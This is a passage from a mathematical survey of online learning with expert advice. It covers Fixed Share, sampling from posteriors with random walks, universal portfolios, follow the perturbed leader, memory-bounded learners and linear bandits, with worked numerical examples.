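where $v_q$ is the list of weights after the Bayesian update in round $q$, and $v_0$ is uniform. An expert that held nearly all the weight for a tenth of the past rounds receives about $\alpha/10$ in every round, compared with $\alpha/1{,}000{,}000$ under Fixed Share, so it recovers quickly when it becomes useful again. The learner only has to store a running average, and the work per round remains proportional to $N$. Giving recent rounds more weight improves the bound, but the learner then has to store all the past weights, or approximate them with about $N\ln t$ numbers.

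It was unclear for a decade whether this update was Bayesian. Koolen and colleagues showed that it is, using *specialists*, which are experts that forecast only in the rounds when they are "awake". Each specialist pairs one of the original experts with a set of awake rounds. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts. The calculation treats a sleeping specialist as if it had made that same forecast, so its weight doesn't change.

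There is one specialist for every expert and every pattern, but many of them share the same future. If the prior makes a specialist fall asleep with a small fixed probability $\sigma$ and wake with a small fixed probability $\omega$, two numbers per expert are enough. Let $a_t(i)$ be the total weight of expert $i$'s awake specialists, $s_t(i)$ that of its sleeping ones, and $P_t$ the probability that the learner's forecast gave to the outcome. Then

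$$a_{t+1}(i) = (1-\sigma)\,a_t(i)\,\frac{p_t(i)}{P_t} + \omega\,s_t(i),$$

and the sleeping weights follow a matching rule. Bousquet and Warmuth's update corresponds to a different prior over the patterns.

The best sequence in the example consists of three specialists that take turns being awake. The specialist mixture avoids the NP-hard sum because it does not require exactly one of them to be awake in each round. Dropping this requirement also increases the regret, because the bound counts every switch twice, once when one specialist falls asleep and once when another wakes. The resulting bound is about 1,220 nats, compared with 1,937 for Fixed Share and 702 for the intractable mixture.

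### Very large base classes

The driver in the previous section has $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ routes to choose from. Fixed Share needs a weight for each route, and the path recursion can't directly shorten the calculation. Under exponential weights, a route's weight is a product over its street segments. Fixed Share then adds the same constant to every route's weight, so the weight is no longer a product. After $t$ rounds it is a sum of $t$ products, one for each round in which that route might have become the best.

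The learner can handle each product separately by starting a new copy of the path algorithm every morning and mixing the copies' predictions. On morning 10,000 it runs 10,000 copies, and the total work over $T$ rounds grows with $T^2$.

Running one copy and restarting it at regular intervals would take less computation, but the best interval depends on how often conditions change. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) proves this for a learner that also incurs a penalty each time it changes its decision. With a restart every $b$ rounds, its regret can be of order $T/\sqrt b$ even if the best decision never changes, because it restarts $T/b$ times and adds about $\sqrt b$ to its regret each time. If the best decision changes $\tau$ times, regret can be of order $b\tau$, up to a logarithmic factor.

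György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, instead keep several copies with different lifetimes. A copy that starts in a round numbered $2^u$ times an odd number runs for $g\,2^u$ rounds. With $g=1$, the copies running in round 10,000 started in rounds 8,192, 9,216, 9,728, 9,984 and 10,000. The driver's calculation then takes about 4,200 multiplications that morning instead of 8.4 million.

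The disadvantage is that a copy may stop while the best route is still the same. With $g=1$, covering a segment of $L$ rounds can take about $\log_2 L + 1$ successive copies, each of which has to learn from scratch. For log loss and similar losses, the regret bound exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of order $\ln T$. Letting $g$ grow like $T^\gamma$, for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, removes this factor, but the number of copies then grows like $T^\gamma \ln T$.

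György and colleagues note that an earlier method by Hazan and Seshadhri corresponds to $g=4$. Hazan and Seshadhri designed it for low *adaptive regret*, which means doing nearly as well on every interval of rounds as the best single expert for that interval. Low adaptive regret implies low tracking regret, since we can add up the regret over the segments of the best sequence.

These methods remove the computation needed to consider every sequence, but the learner still has to run the base experts. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes Fixed Share's running time as linear in the number of experts only when their predictions are already available. Experts that learn can require more computation. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, ask whether such an expert should learn from all the data or only from the segments in which it is the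 best one. If it learns only from its own segments, its forecast depends on when they began, so the learner may have to run several copies of it.

Restarting copies also requires an efficient algorithm for the base class. The path recursion is one for the driver, and gradient methods can track the best point in a convex set when the losses are convex. If the base class is the $2^n$ truth assignments of the clause game, computing the exact forecast of even one copy is #P-hard.

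## Can a sample of hypotheses replace the whole sum?

When losses are bounded, exponential weights needs only one draw from the posterior per round, because its regret bound concerns the expected loss of such a draw. The sampler can also be approximate. If the probability it gives to every set of hypotheses is within 0.001 of the correct one, the expected loss per round rises by at most 0.001. For $2^{100}$ experts and 10,000 rounds, this error raises the regret bound from 589 to 599.

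A random walk can make such draws without computing the normalising sum. At each step it proposes a neighbour $g$ of the current hypothesis $h$ and moves there with probability $\min(1, w(g)/w(h))$, where $w$ is the weight. If the walk is as likely to propose $g$ from $h$ as $h$ from $g$, then in the long run it moves from $h$ to $g$ as often as from $g$ to $h$, because both frequencies are proportional to $\min(w(h), w(g))$. It therefore ends up visiting each hypothesis in proportion to its weight. Such a walk is a *Markov chain*, meaning that its next step depends only on its current position. It *mixes* quickly if it gets close to the right proportions in few steps.

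### Sampling is as hard as approximate counting

*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proved that approximate sampling and approximate counting are equivalent for *self-reducible* problems. A problem is self-reducible if its solutions divide into groups, each of which is the solution set of a smaller problem of the same kind. Satisfiability is an example, since setting $x_1$ to true or false leaves a formula with one fewer variable.

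Vigoda (2006), in *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, proves that counting and sampling are equivalent for *matchings*, sets of links in a network that share no nodes. To count matchings with a sampler, the method deletes the links one at a time. Before each deletion, it draws random matchings and records the fraction that don't use that link. A chain of three links has 5 matchings, and deleting its links in order leaves 3, then 2, then 1. The fractions are $3/5$, $2/3$ and $1/2$, and the inverse of their product is 5, the original number of matchings.

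Each fraction is at least $1/2$, because removing the link from each matching that uses it gives a distinct matching that doesn't. A few samples therefore estimate each fraction well, even when matchings are a tiny share of all sets of links.

In the other direction, a learner with an approximate counter can build a matching link by link, including each link with its estimated probability. The small errors in these estimates multiply, so Vigoda adds a final step that rejects some matchings to correct the bias.

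Exponential weights has a similar chain of ratios, the factors $Z_t/Z_{t-1}$ from the proof of its regret bound. Averaging $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ over draws from the posterior estimates each ratio, and with $\eta = 0.235$ no ratio is below 0.79. A learner that can sample from each round's posterior can therefore estimate the normalising sum by multiplying these estimates.

Sampling is still subject to the hardness of approximate counting. In the clause game, a draw from the posterior is a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard to find. But sampling avoids the extra difficulty of exact counting. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) gives a randomised polynomial-time method that draws solutions exactly uniformly if it can call a solver for NP problems.

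### Universal portfolios

Sampling works best for some continuous classes. A *constant rebalanced portfolio* keeps a fixed fraction of its money in each of $d$ assets by trading every day. *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* (Kalai and Vempala, 2002) gives an example in which one stock never changes price and another alternately halves and doubles. Holding either stock alone never more than doubles an investor's money, but rebalancing to half in each stock every day multiplies the money by $9/8$ every two days, or by about 360 in 100 days.

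Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio* divides the money evenly among all constant rebalanced portfolios and never moves money between them. Its wealth is therefore the average of their wealths. This average equals the normalising sum when the loss is the negative logarithm of each day's growth factor and $\eta = 1$. For $d$ assets over $T$ days, regret against the best of these portfolios is at most $(d-1)\ln(T+1)$, or about 62 nats for 10 assets and 1,000 days.

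To invest on the next day, the learner needs the average portfolio, weighted by past wealth. Computing it by direct integration takes time of order $T^{d-1}$, which is $10^{27}$ in this example. Averaging over uniformly random portfolios can require as many samples, because the share of portfolios that did well can be as small as $1/T^{d-1}$. Kalai and Vempala expect this simpler sampling method to be good enough in calm markets.

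Their own method draws portfolios with probability proportional to past wealth. A random walk starts with equal amounts in every asset and repeatedly tries to move a small fixed amount between a random asset and the last one. It mixes in polynomial time because wealth is a *log-concave* function of the portfolio, meaning that its logarithm is concave, so the walk doesn't have to cross a region of bad portfolios to get from one good portfolio to another. The learner averages many draws because portfolio selection uses a form of log loss, for which a single draw approximates the mixture poorly.

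A polynomial running time can still be very long. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard, 2022) gives a running time of about $d^4T^{14}$ per day when $T$ is larger than $d$. For 10 assets and 1,000 days, that is $10^{46}$ operations per day, far more than direct integration needs. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, the polynomial bound is smaller only when there are about 17 assets or more.

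Later methods avoid sampling. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) gave the first method with logarithmic regret that wasn't based on Cover's algorithm. It takes time of order $Td^{2.5}$ per day, but its regret grows like $d^2(\ln T)^4$. Jézéquel and colleagues match Cover's regret up to a constant factor in about $d^2T$ steps per day, or $10^5$ in the example. Their learner chooses the portfolio that minimises past losses plus a penalty. They derive the penalty by approximating Cover's posterior with a truncated Gaussian. A simpler penalty, once conjectured to be optimal, can lead to regret that grows like $2^d$.

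### Online logistic regression

In logistic regression, the learner sees a list of $d$ numbers $x$ and forecasts a "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\langle\theta,x\rangle})$, where $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each vector $\theta$ of length at most $B$ is a hypothesis. Once $B$ grows as fast as $\ln T$, every learner that picks one $\theta$ in each round can have regret of order $\sqrt T$. *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper*, cited here as *Logistic Regression* (2018), avoids this limit with a mixture whose regret is of order $d\ln(BT)$.

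That mixture had a running time of about $B^{18}T^{37}$. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) reduces it to about $B^3T^5$ by replacing the uniform prior on a ball with a Gaussian prior. The posterior is then strongly log-concave and has no boundary for the walk to hit.

Each walk starts a round where it ended the last one and moves to the new posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. The learner averages the forecasts of many independent walks, then shifts the average slightly towards one half so that sampling error can't produce a forecast of zero and an infinite loss.

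| Method | Regret | Total time | Time for $B=10$, $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $B\sqrt T$ | $T$ | $10^3$ |
| AIOLI | $dB\ln T$ | $TB^2$ | $10^5$ |
| Mixture, uniform prior | $d\ln(BT)$ | $B^{18}T^{37}$ | $10^{129}$ |
| Mixture, Gaussian prior | $d\ln(BT)$ | $B^3T^5$ | $10^{18}$ |

The running times treat $d$ as a constant and omit constant and logarithmic factors. AIOLI, from *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020), avoids sampling by using quadratic approximations to the losses. Unlike the fast portfolio method, it loses some accuracy, because its regret bound grows with $B$ instead of $\ln B$.

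Sampling can be much faster when the posterior changes slowly. Each round multiplies every weight by a factor between $e^{-\eta}$ and 1, so a small learning rate makes consecutive posteriors nearly identical. *Efficient Sampling from Time-Varying Log-Concave Distributions* (Narayanan and Rakhlin, 2013) shows that one step of a random walk per round can then be enough. *Online Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Lee and Mangoubi, 2019) gives an algorithm that samples to within a fixed error of the posterior, using a number of gradient evaluations per round that grows only like a power of $\ln T$. Its conditions cover logistic regression with sufficiently regular data.

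### Approximating the permanent

Random walks can also sample from a discrete class whose exact sum is #P-hard to compute. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries. Under exponential weights, the total weight of all permutations is the permanent of a matrix with positive entries, so the airline that assigns $n$ planes to $n$ routes can use the algorithm to draw an assignment from almost the right distribution.

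Their walk moves among complete assignments and assignments that leave one plane and one route unmatched. The incomplete ones let the walk rearrange an assignment step by step, but they can vastly outnumber the complete ones. When they do, the walk almost never produces a usable draw. The algorithm therefore gives each of the $n^2$ possible unmatched pairs its own correction factor, chosen so that the assignments leaving that pair unmatched have about the same total weight as all the complete assignments together. The walk then spends about one step in $n^2+1$ at a complete assignment.

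The right correction factors depend on the unknown sums, so the algorithm starts from a matrix with all entries equal, for which the factors are easy to compute. It then gradually changes this matrix into the airline's matrix, using samples at each stage to update the factors.

A later version by Ivona Bezáková and colleagues takes about $n^7$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 planes, that is more than a billion steps, so the exact path recursion, with its 10 million segments, is faster. For 100 planes, the later version takes about $10^{14}$ steps, while the recursion has more than $2^{100}$ segments. PermELearn doesn't need the permanent and has a better regret bound, so the airline has little reason to sample unless it needs the posterior itself.

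### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose a hypothesis assigns each of 20 people to team 0 or team 1. In each round the learner sees two people and predicts whether they are on the same team. Each of the 190 pairs has come up once, and the answer was always "same". A hypothesis with $k$ people on team 1 has made $k(20-k)$ mistakes, so with $\eta = 1/2$ its weight is $e^{-k(20-k)/2}$. The two hypotheses that put everyone on one team have weight 1, and together they hold almost all the probability.

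A walk that moves one person at a time must pass through an even split to get from one of these hypotheses to the other. There are 184,756 even splits, but each has made 100 mistakes, so their total weight is only about $3.6 \times 10^{-17}$. If the walk starts with everyone on team 0, its chance of reaching an even split within a billion steps is less than 4 in 100 million. With 40 people, the total weight of the even splits is about $2 \times 10^{-76}$. Running the walk longer is impractical because the time it needs grows at least exponentially with the number of people.

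Narayanan and Rakhlin compare such a distribution to a dumbbell, in which a local walk stays in one half for a long time. The usual measure of the bottleneck is *conductance*, the smallest chance that a walk inside a region leaves it on the next step, taken over all regions with at most half the total probability.

Getting stuck can ruin the predictions. Suppose the learner next predicts the teams of ten people, one at a time, and all ten turn out to be on team 1. A fresh draw from the true posterior in each round would make about 1.6 mistakes on average, because the weight of the team-0 hypothesis falls quickly. A walk stuck at that hypothesis would almost certainly make ten. The learner can't detect the problem beforehand from the walk's output, because a stuck walk looks just like one that has converged.

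This posterior is still easy to sample in other ways. After the first 190 rounds, the learner can draw the size of team 1 from its 21 possible values and then choose a random group of that size. It could also add a step to the walk that switches everyone's team at once, much as jumps between probable trees fixed the walk over context trees. Both methods require knowing where the peaks are, which in the clause game would mean knowing the satisfying assignments. Follow the perturbed leader replaces the walk with one randomised optimisation per round, but that optimisation also has to find a good hypothesis.

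### Keeping only a few experts in memory

A learner could also keep a small, changing sample of the experts, instead of storing a total loss for each of the $N$ experts as Hedge does. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner with memory $S$ has regret at least of order $\sqrt{NT/S}$ over $T$ days, even when each day's losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Regret close to Hedge's therefore requires memory close to $N$. The paper's algorithms come near this limit when the days arrive in random order, but for arbitrary losses they need the best expert to make few mistakes.

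Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, removed that condition for an *oblivious* adversary, one that fixes all the losses in advance. Their learner runs exponential weights on a small pool of experts and regularly adds a few at random. It removes an expert only if an older member of the pool has done nearly as well since that expert joined. Keeping the experts with the lowest average loss would not work, because newcomers on a lucky streak could push out the best expert.

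This works because the best expert, if added to the pool today, would either be removed later or stay forever. If it would be removed, some older member must do nearly as well in the meantime, and the learner can rely on that member instead. If it would stay, the learner may do badly until it draws the best expert. With one random newcomer per period, drawing it takes about $N$ such periods on average.

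With memory $N^\delta$, the first version had regret of order $T^{2/(2+\delta)}$, ignoring factors that depend on $N$. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lowered this to $T^{1/(1+\delta)}$. With memory $S$, *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) achieved regret of $\sqrt{NT/S}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The algorithm's running time per round is proportional to its memory, so it reduces computation as well as storage.

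The learner can do all this without knowing which expert is best. Identifying even an approximately best expert takes memory of order $N$. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) finds a similar gap when the learner sees only the loss of the expert it follows.

An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle because it can raise the losses of experts the learner has recently followed. Peng and Rubinstein show that if the adversary sees the learner's past choices, memory of about $\sqrt N$ is necessary and sufficient for average regret to tend to zero. If it also sees the learner's current probabilities, the learner needs memory of about $N$. Hedge uses that much memory and has low regret against all these adversaries.

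*Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reduces how much the learner has to observe. Against an oblivious adversary, it follows one expert a day and checks the loss of one other. Its memory grows only as a power of $\log T$, and its regret on every interval of $L$ days is about $\sqrt{NL}$. This regret is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed number of observations a day.

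With a million experts and 100 million rounds, a learner that can store 10,000 numbers has regret of about 100,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 26,000 for Hedge. The method is impractical for $2^{100}$ experts, because even with memory for $10^{12}$ numbers, the learner would need more than $10^{18}$ rounds before its regret bound fell below the largest possible total loss. Regret grows with $\sqrt N$, instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$ as in Hedge, because a learner with no information about how the experts are related can find a good one only by chance.

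## Can optimisation with random noise replace averaging?

For many large classes, finding the best hypothesis is much easier than averaging over all of them. The airline's sum over assignments of planes to routes is #P-hard, but a standard algorithm finds the cheapest assignment of $n$ planes in about $n^3$ steps. *Follow the perturbed leader* adds random noise to the past losses, uses such an algorithm to find the hypothesis with the lowest noisy total, and follows that hypothesis.

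### Why the leader needs noise

Without noise, the learner follows the expert with the smallest total loss so far. The earlier example in which this fails depended on how the learner breaks ties. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives an example that avoids ties. Two experts lose 0 and $1/2$ in the first round, and their losses then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the learner always follows the expert about to lose 1.

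An adversary can defeat any other deterministic learner too. But if the losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, following the leader is optimal, as Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

James Hannan proposed adding noise in 1957. In one version that Kalai and Vempala analyse, the learner gives each expert $i$ a random bonus $q_i \ge 0$ with $P(q_i > x) = e^{-\eta x}$, so the average bonus is $1/\eta$. In round $t$ the learner follows the expert with the smallest $L_{t-1}(i) - q_i$.

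For 1,000 rounds of the alternating losses, a suitable $\eta$ is about 0.026, which makes the average bonus 38. The experts' total losses never differ by more than $1/2$, so the learner stays with one expert throughout unless the two bonuses are within $1/2$ of each other. That happens with probability 1.3%, and the expected regret is about 7, compared with about 500 without noise.

### The regret bound

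The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that sees each round's losses before choosing. Let $i_t$ be the expert with the smallest total loss after round $t$, and let $\ell_t(i)$ be expert $i$'s loss in that round. The *be-the-leader lemma* states that following $i_t$ in every round $t$ gives no regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i_t) \le L_T(i_T).$$

For one round the two sides are equal. If the lemma holds for $T-1$ rounds, the imaginary learner has lost at most $L_{T-1}(i_{T-1})$ after those rounds. This is at most $L_{T-1}(i_T)$, because $i_{T-1}$ is the leader after $T-1$ rounds. Adding $\ell_T(i_T)$ to both sides gives the result for $T$ rounds.

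We can include the bonuses by treating $-q_i$ as expert $i$'s loss in an extra round 0. By the lemma, the imaginary learner then loses at most $L_{\text{best}} + \max_i q_i - q_{\text{best}}$ in the real rounds. The expected value of the largest of $N$ bonuses is at most $(1+\ln N)/\eta$, and that of the best expert's bonus is $1/\eta$, so the imaginary learner's expected regret is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$.

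The noise also keeps the real learner close to the imaginary one. Suppose the real learner follows expert $i$, and fix the other experts' bonuses. Expert $i$ leads because $q_i$ is above some threshold $v$. Given this, $q_i$ is also above $v+1$ with probability at least $e^{-\eta}$. Expert $i$ then still leads after the round, because its total loss rises by at most 1 and the others' totals can't fall. The imaginary learner therefore follows each expert with at least $e^{-\eta}$ times the real learner's probability, so the real learner's expected loss is at most $\eta$ higher per round. Altogether,

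$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T,$$

which is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for the best $\eta$. For $2^{100}$ experts and 10,000 rounds this is 1,665, compared with 589 for exponential weights. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, compare bounds that depend on the best expert's loss, where the gap is only a factor of $\sqrt2$, and think that the difference is probably real.

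The learner can draw the bonuses once if the adversary fixes all the losses in advance. An adversary that reacts to the learner's choices could work out the bonuses from them, so the learner has to draw new bonuses every round. Hutter and Poland prove that the same bounds hold in this case.

### Gumbel noise gives exponential weights

Noise drawn from the *Gumbel distribution* reproduces exponential weights exactly, as Xiao (2015) and Hartline point out. The learner draws an independent $G_i$ from this distribution for each expert and follows the expert with the largest $-\eta L_i + G_i$.

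To see why this works, write $G_i = -\ln E_i$, where $E_i$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let $w_i = e^{-\eta L_i}$. The learner then picks the expert with the smallest $E_i/w_i$. This ratio is the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $w_i$, and the probability that expert $i$'s event comes first is

$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i x}\prod_{j\ne i}e^{-w_j x}\,dx = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

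The learner has drawn an expert from the posterior without computing the normalising sum, but it needed a separate random number for every expert. With $2^{100}$ experts, that is no easier than computing the sum directly. An efficient algorithm for this noisy maximisation would also sample efficiently from the posterior, and such sampling is NP-hard in the clause game.

Replacing the average with an optimisation therefore reduces computation only when many hypotheses share a few random numbers, so that an ordinary optimisation algorithm can handle the noise.

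### Noise on streets instead of routes

The driver choosing among $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ routes can add a random number to the total delay on each of the 840 street segments, then take the route with the smallest sum of these perturbed delays. Finding that route takes one backward pass through the grid, using the earlier path recursion with the sum replaced by a minimum.

Kalai and Vempala prove a bound for any class with additive losses. Let the noise on each component be uniform between 0 and $B$. Let $D$ be the largest number of components in which two hypotheses differ, $R$ the largest loss of a hypothesis in one round, and $A$ the largest sum of all the components' losses in one round. With this noise, the imaginary learner's total loss exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most $DB$.

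For stability, think of the past delays plus noise as a random point in a cube with sides of length $B$. The new delays shift this cube, and the old and new cubes overlap except for at most a fraction $A/B$ of their volume. Points in the overlap lead to the same routes for both learners. Outside it, their losses differ by at most $R$. Regret is therefore at most

$$DB + \frac{RAT}{B},$$

or $2\sqrt{DRAT}$ for the best $B$.

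For the driver, $D = 80$, $R = 40$ and $A = 840$. Over 10,000 mornings, the best noise range is about 2,050, which gives a regret bound of about 328,000. The bound for exponential weights is 14,300, and the largest possible loss is 400,000. Since the path recursion is also fast, the driver has little reason to use noise instead.

The airline has a better reason to use noise, because it can add noise to its $n^2$ total losses and solve one assignment problem per day, which takes about a million steps for 100 planes. PermELearn has a much better regret bound, but its running time per day grows with $n^6$.

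A lazy version calls the optimiser even less often. It chooses the noise so that the noisy totals usually stay the same from one round to the next, and recomputes the best hypothesis only when they change. Kalai and Vempala apply this to binary search trees, where the loss is the number of comparisons needed to look up an item. There are about $9 \times 10^{56}$ such trees for 100 items. Over a million lookups, the learner rebuilds its tree at most about 10,000 times in expectation, and its average lookup takes at most two more comparisons than with the best fixed tree. The lazy version's guarantee holds only if the adversary fixes the losses in advance.

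Like PermELearn, these methods don't provide the mixture's forecasts under log loss. Kalai and Vempala left open whether the methods can be extended to nonlinear problems such as portfolio selection.

### Infinitely many experts

With infinitely many experts, some expert would always have an arbitrarily large bonus. Hutter and Poland prevent this by giving expert $i$ a penalty $k_i$, where $e^{-k_i}$ is its prior weight and the weights sum to at most 1. The learner follows the expert with the smallest value of

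$$L_{t-1}(i) + \frac{k_i - q_i}{\eta_t},$$

where the $q_i$ now have mean 1. The expected value of the largest $q_i - k_i$ is at most 1, however many experts there are. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$, regret against expert $i$ is at most $(k_i+2)\sqrt T$.

The regret bound grows in proportion to $k_i$ instead of $\sqrt{k_i}$, because the best learning rate depends on the penalty $k_i$ of an expert that the learner can't identify in advance. Hutter and Poland improve the bound by grouping experts with similar penalties. Each group has its own perturbed leader and learning rate, and another perturbed leader chooses among the groups. The bound is then about $2\sqrt{2Tk_i}$ when $k_i$ is large.

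Suppose the best expert has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, so $k_i \approx 693$. Over 10,000 rounds the simple bound is about 69,500, which is useless because the learner can't lose more than 10,000. The bound with groups is about 9,000.

The guarantee covers even the class of all computable predictors, but the learner would have to minimise over infinitely many experts in each round. Hutter and Poland suggest letting expert $i$ enter only in round $\tau_i$, which makes each round's pool finite and adds about $\tau_i$ to the regret. With $\tau_i = k_i$ the bounds stay similar, but the pool can contain $e^t$ experts by round $t$. Adding only one expert per round would keep the pool small, but an expert with $2^{100}$ others ahead of it would not enter for about $10^{30}$ rounds. The calculation is finite but still inefficient, because the experts share no components.

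### Noise from made-up data

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2016) extends perturbation to losses that aren't sums over components. The learner adds a few randomly weighted synthetic examples to the real data, then calls an *optimisation oracle*, a subroutine that returns the best hypothesis for any data set. A learner is *oracle-efficient* if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step.

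The synthetic examples must distinguish every hypothesis from every other. More precisely, the requirement concerns a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each random weight. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that the column's weight multiplies. No two rows may be identical, and each column may contain at most $\kappa$ different values, which must be at least $\delta$ apart.

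The oracle must also be able to process the noise. For each column, there must be a small weighted set of ordinary examples on which the hypotheses' scores differ by exactly as much as their entries do. With $J$ columns, regret is then of order

$$J\sqrt{T\kappa/\delta},$$

and the learner calls the oracle once per round. The learner can change its hypothesis only if the entry in some column changes. One new observation can change the entry in a given column only if that column's random weight lies in one of a few intervals of length about $1/\delta$. If the weights are spread over a range of $\sqrt{T\kappa/\delta}$, this rarely happens.

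The main application is auctions. A seller sets a reserve price for each bidder and ignores bids below it. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the second-highest remaining bid or their own reserve price, whichever is larger. With 10 bidders and 100 possible prices for each, there are $10^{20}$ possible auctions.

One synthetic example per bidder is enough to distinguish any two choices of reserve prices, because when bidder $i$ bids 1 and everyone else bids 0, the revenue is bidder $i$'s reserve price. But each example's column of revenues has 100 possible values only 0.01 apart, so the regret bound is of order $1{,}000\sqrt T$. Dudík and colleagues instead use one column for each binary digit of each price. This takes 70 columns of 0s and 1s and lowers the bound to about $100\sqrt T$, ignoring constants.

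We can reproduce these digits with bids. Suppose there are three possible prices, and only one bidder bids above 0. The first data set contains bids of $1/3$, $2/3$ and 1 with weights 3, 2 and 4, and the second contains the same bids with weights 6, 0 and 3.

| Reserve price | Binary digits | Revenue, first data set | Revenue, second data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 01 | 3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
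| 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The first revenue is always 3 plus the first digit, and the second is 2 plus the second digit. An oracle that finds the best reserve prices for real bids can therefore process the noise without changes. No known algorithm finds these prices in polynomial time in the worst case, but integer-programming software often finds them quickly.

The clause game also meets the conditions. The one-literal clauses $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all labelled "true", distinguish every pair of assignments, with $\kappa = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. A learner with an oracle that finds the assignment with the most correct labels therefore has regret of order $n\sqrt T$, even when some labels are wrong. The oracle's task is NP-hard, but the learner never has to count assignments. The constants in the proof are large, so for $n = 100$ the bound is below the largest possible loss only after more than 100,000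 rounds.

*Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which the regret of a variant of the method depends on the best hypothesis's loss instead of $T$. Some classes have no suitable set of synthetic examples, and Hazan and Koren proved that oracle-efficient learning is impossible in general.

### Optimisers that are only approximately right

When exact optimisation is NP-hard, a fast algorithm may still find an answer whose loss is within a factor $\alpha$ of the smallest. Follow the perturbed leader can fail badly when it uses such an algorithm. The be-the-leader proof applies the optimiser's guarantee once per round, so the error factor can grow to $\alpha^T$ after $T$ rounds. With $\alpha = 1.01$, this is about 21,000 after 1,000 rounds.

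An example from *Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), set for the university course COMS-4771, shows that the problem affects the algorithm as well as the proof. Suppose there are 99 experts and 100 million rounds. For the first million rounds, every expert loses 1 per round. Each expert in turn then loses 1 per round for a million rounds while the others lose nothing. An optimiser with $\alpha = 2$ can always choose the expert that is about to lose, because that expert's past loss is never more than twice the leader's. The learner then loses 100 million, while each expert loses only 2 million. The noise would typically be a few thousand, too small to make much difference.

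Kalai and Vempala avoid this for optimisers that approximate the best solution well in every component. For other optimisers with additive losses, a learner can aim for low *$\alpha$-regret*, its total loss minus $\alpha$ times the best hypothesis's loss. Earlier methods achieved $\alpha$-regret of order $\sqrt T$ but called the optimiser about $T$ or $\sqrt T$ times per round. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (Hazan, Hu and colleagues) reduced this to about $\log T$ calls per round, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of components.

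Their main algorithm uses gradient steps instead of noise. A step may lead to a point that is neither an available decision nor a mixture of available decisions. The learner then calls the approximate optimiser repeatedly with different losses, using each answer to correct the point and adding the returned decision to a list. After enough calls, a suitable random choice from the list does almost as well as the corrected point, whatever losses come next.

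In one application, *max-cut*, the learner divides people into two groups each round, then scores a point if the next pair is split between the groups. Finding the best division for past pairs is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm gets at least 0.878 of the best score. If the best division scores 9,000 in $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the learner is guaranteed about 7,900, minus a term of order $\sqrt T$. If the best division scores 5,500, the guarantee is below 4,830, which is worse than the 5,000 expected from dividing people at random.

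### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

So far the driver has learned the delay on every street each morning. In a *linear bandit* problem, the loss is still additive, but the driver learns only the total time for the chosen route. The best achievable regret in $d$ dimensions is of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Until October 2026, follow the perturbed leader achieved only $dT^{2/3}$ in general, although a method for two special sets of actions had reached $d\sqrt T$.

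*Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (Wei, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$ for general action sets, using only an optimiser for additive losses. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is below the earlier bound once $T$ exceeds about $d^{1.5}$, or 8,000 rounds for $d = 400$. The regret falls to $d\sqrt T$ with a carefully chosen exploration distribution, which can be hard to compute.

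The usual proof for exponential weights bounds the learner's instability by the variance of its actions. Wei shows that with a fixed noise distribution, when two competing actions are very close together, the instability can shrink in proportion to the distance between them, while the variance shrinks with the square of that distance. No fixed distribution therefore satisfies the usual inequality for every set of actions. This shows that the usual argument fails, but not that fixed noise has high regret.

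Wei's solution adapts the noise to past estimates. After each round $\tau$, the learner uses the observed total to calculate an estimate $\hat\theta_\tau$ of the rewards of all the components. In its simplest form, the noise in round $t$ is Gaussian with covariance

$$\lambda I + \sum_{\tau<t}\hat\theta_\tau\hat\theta_\tau^\top,$$

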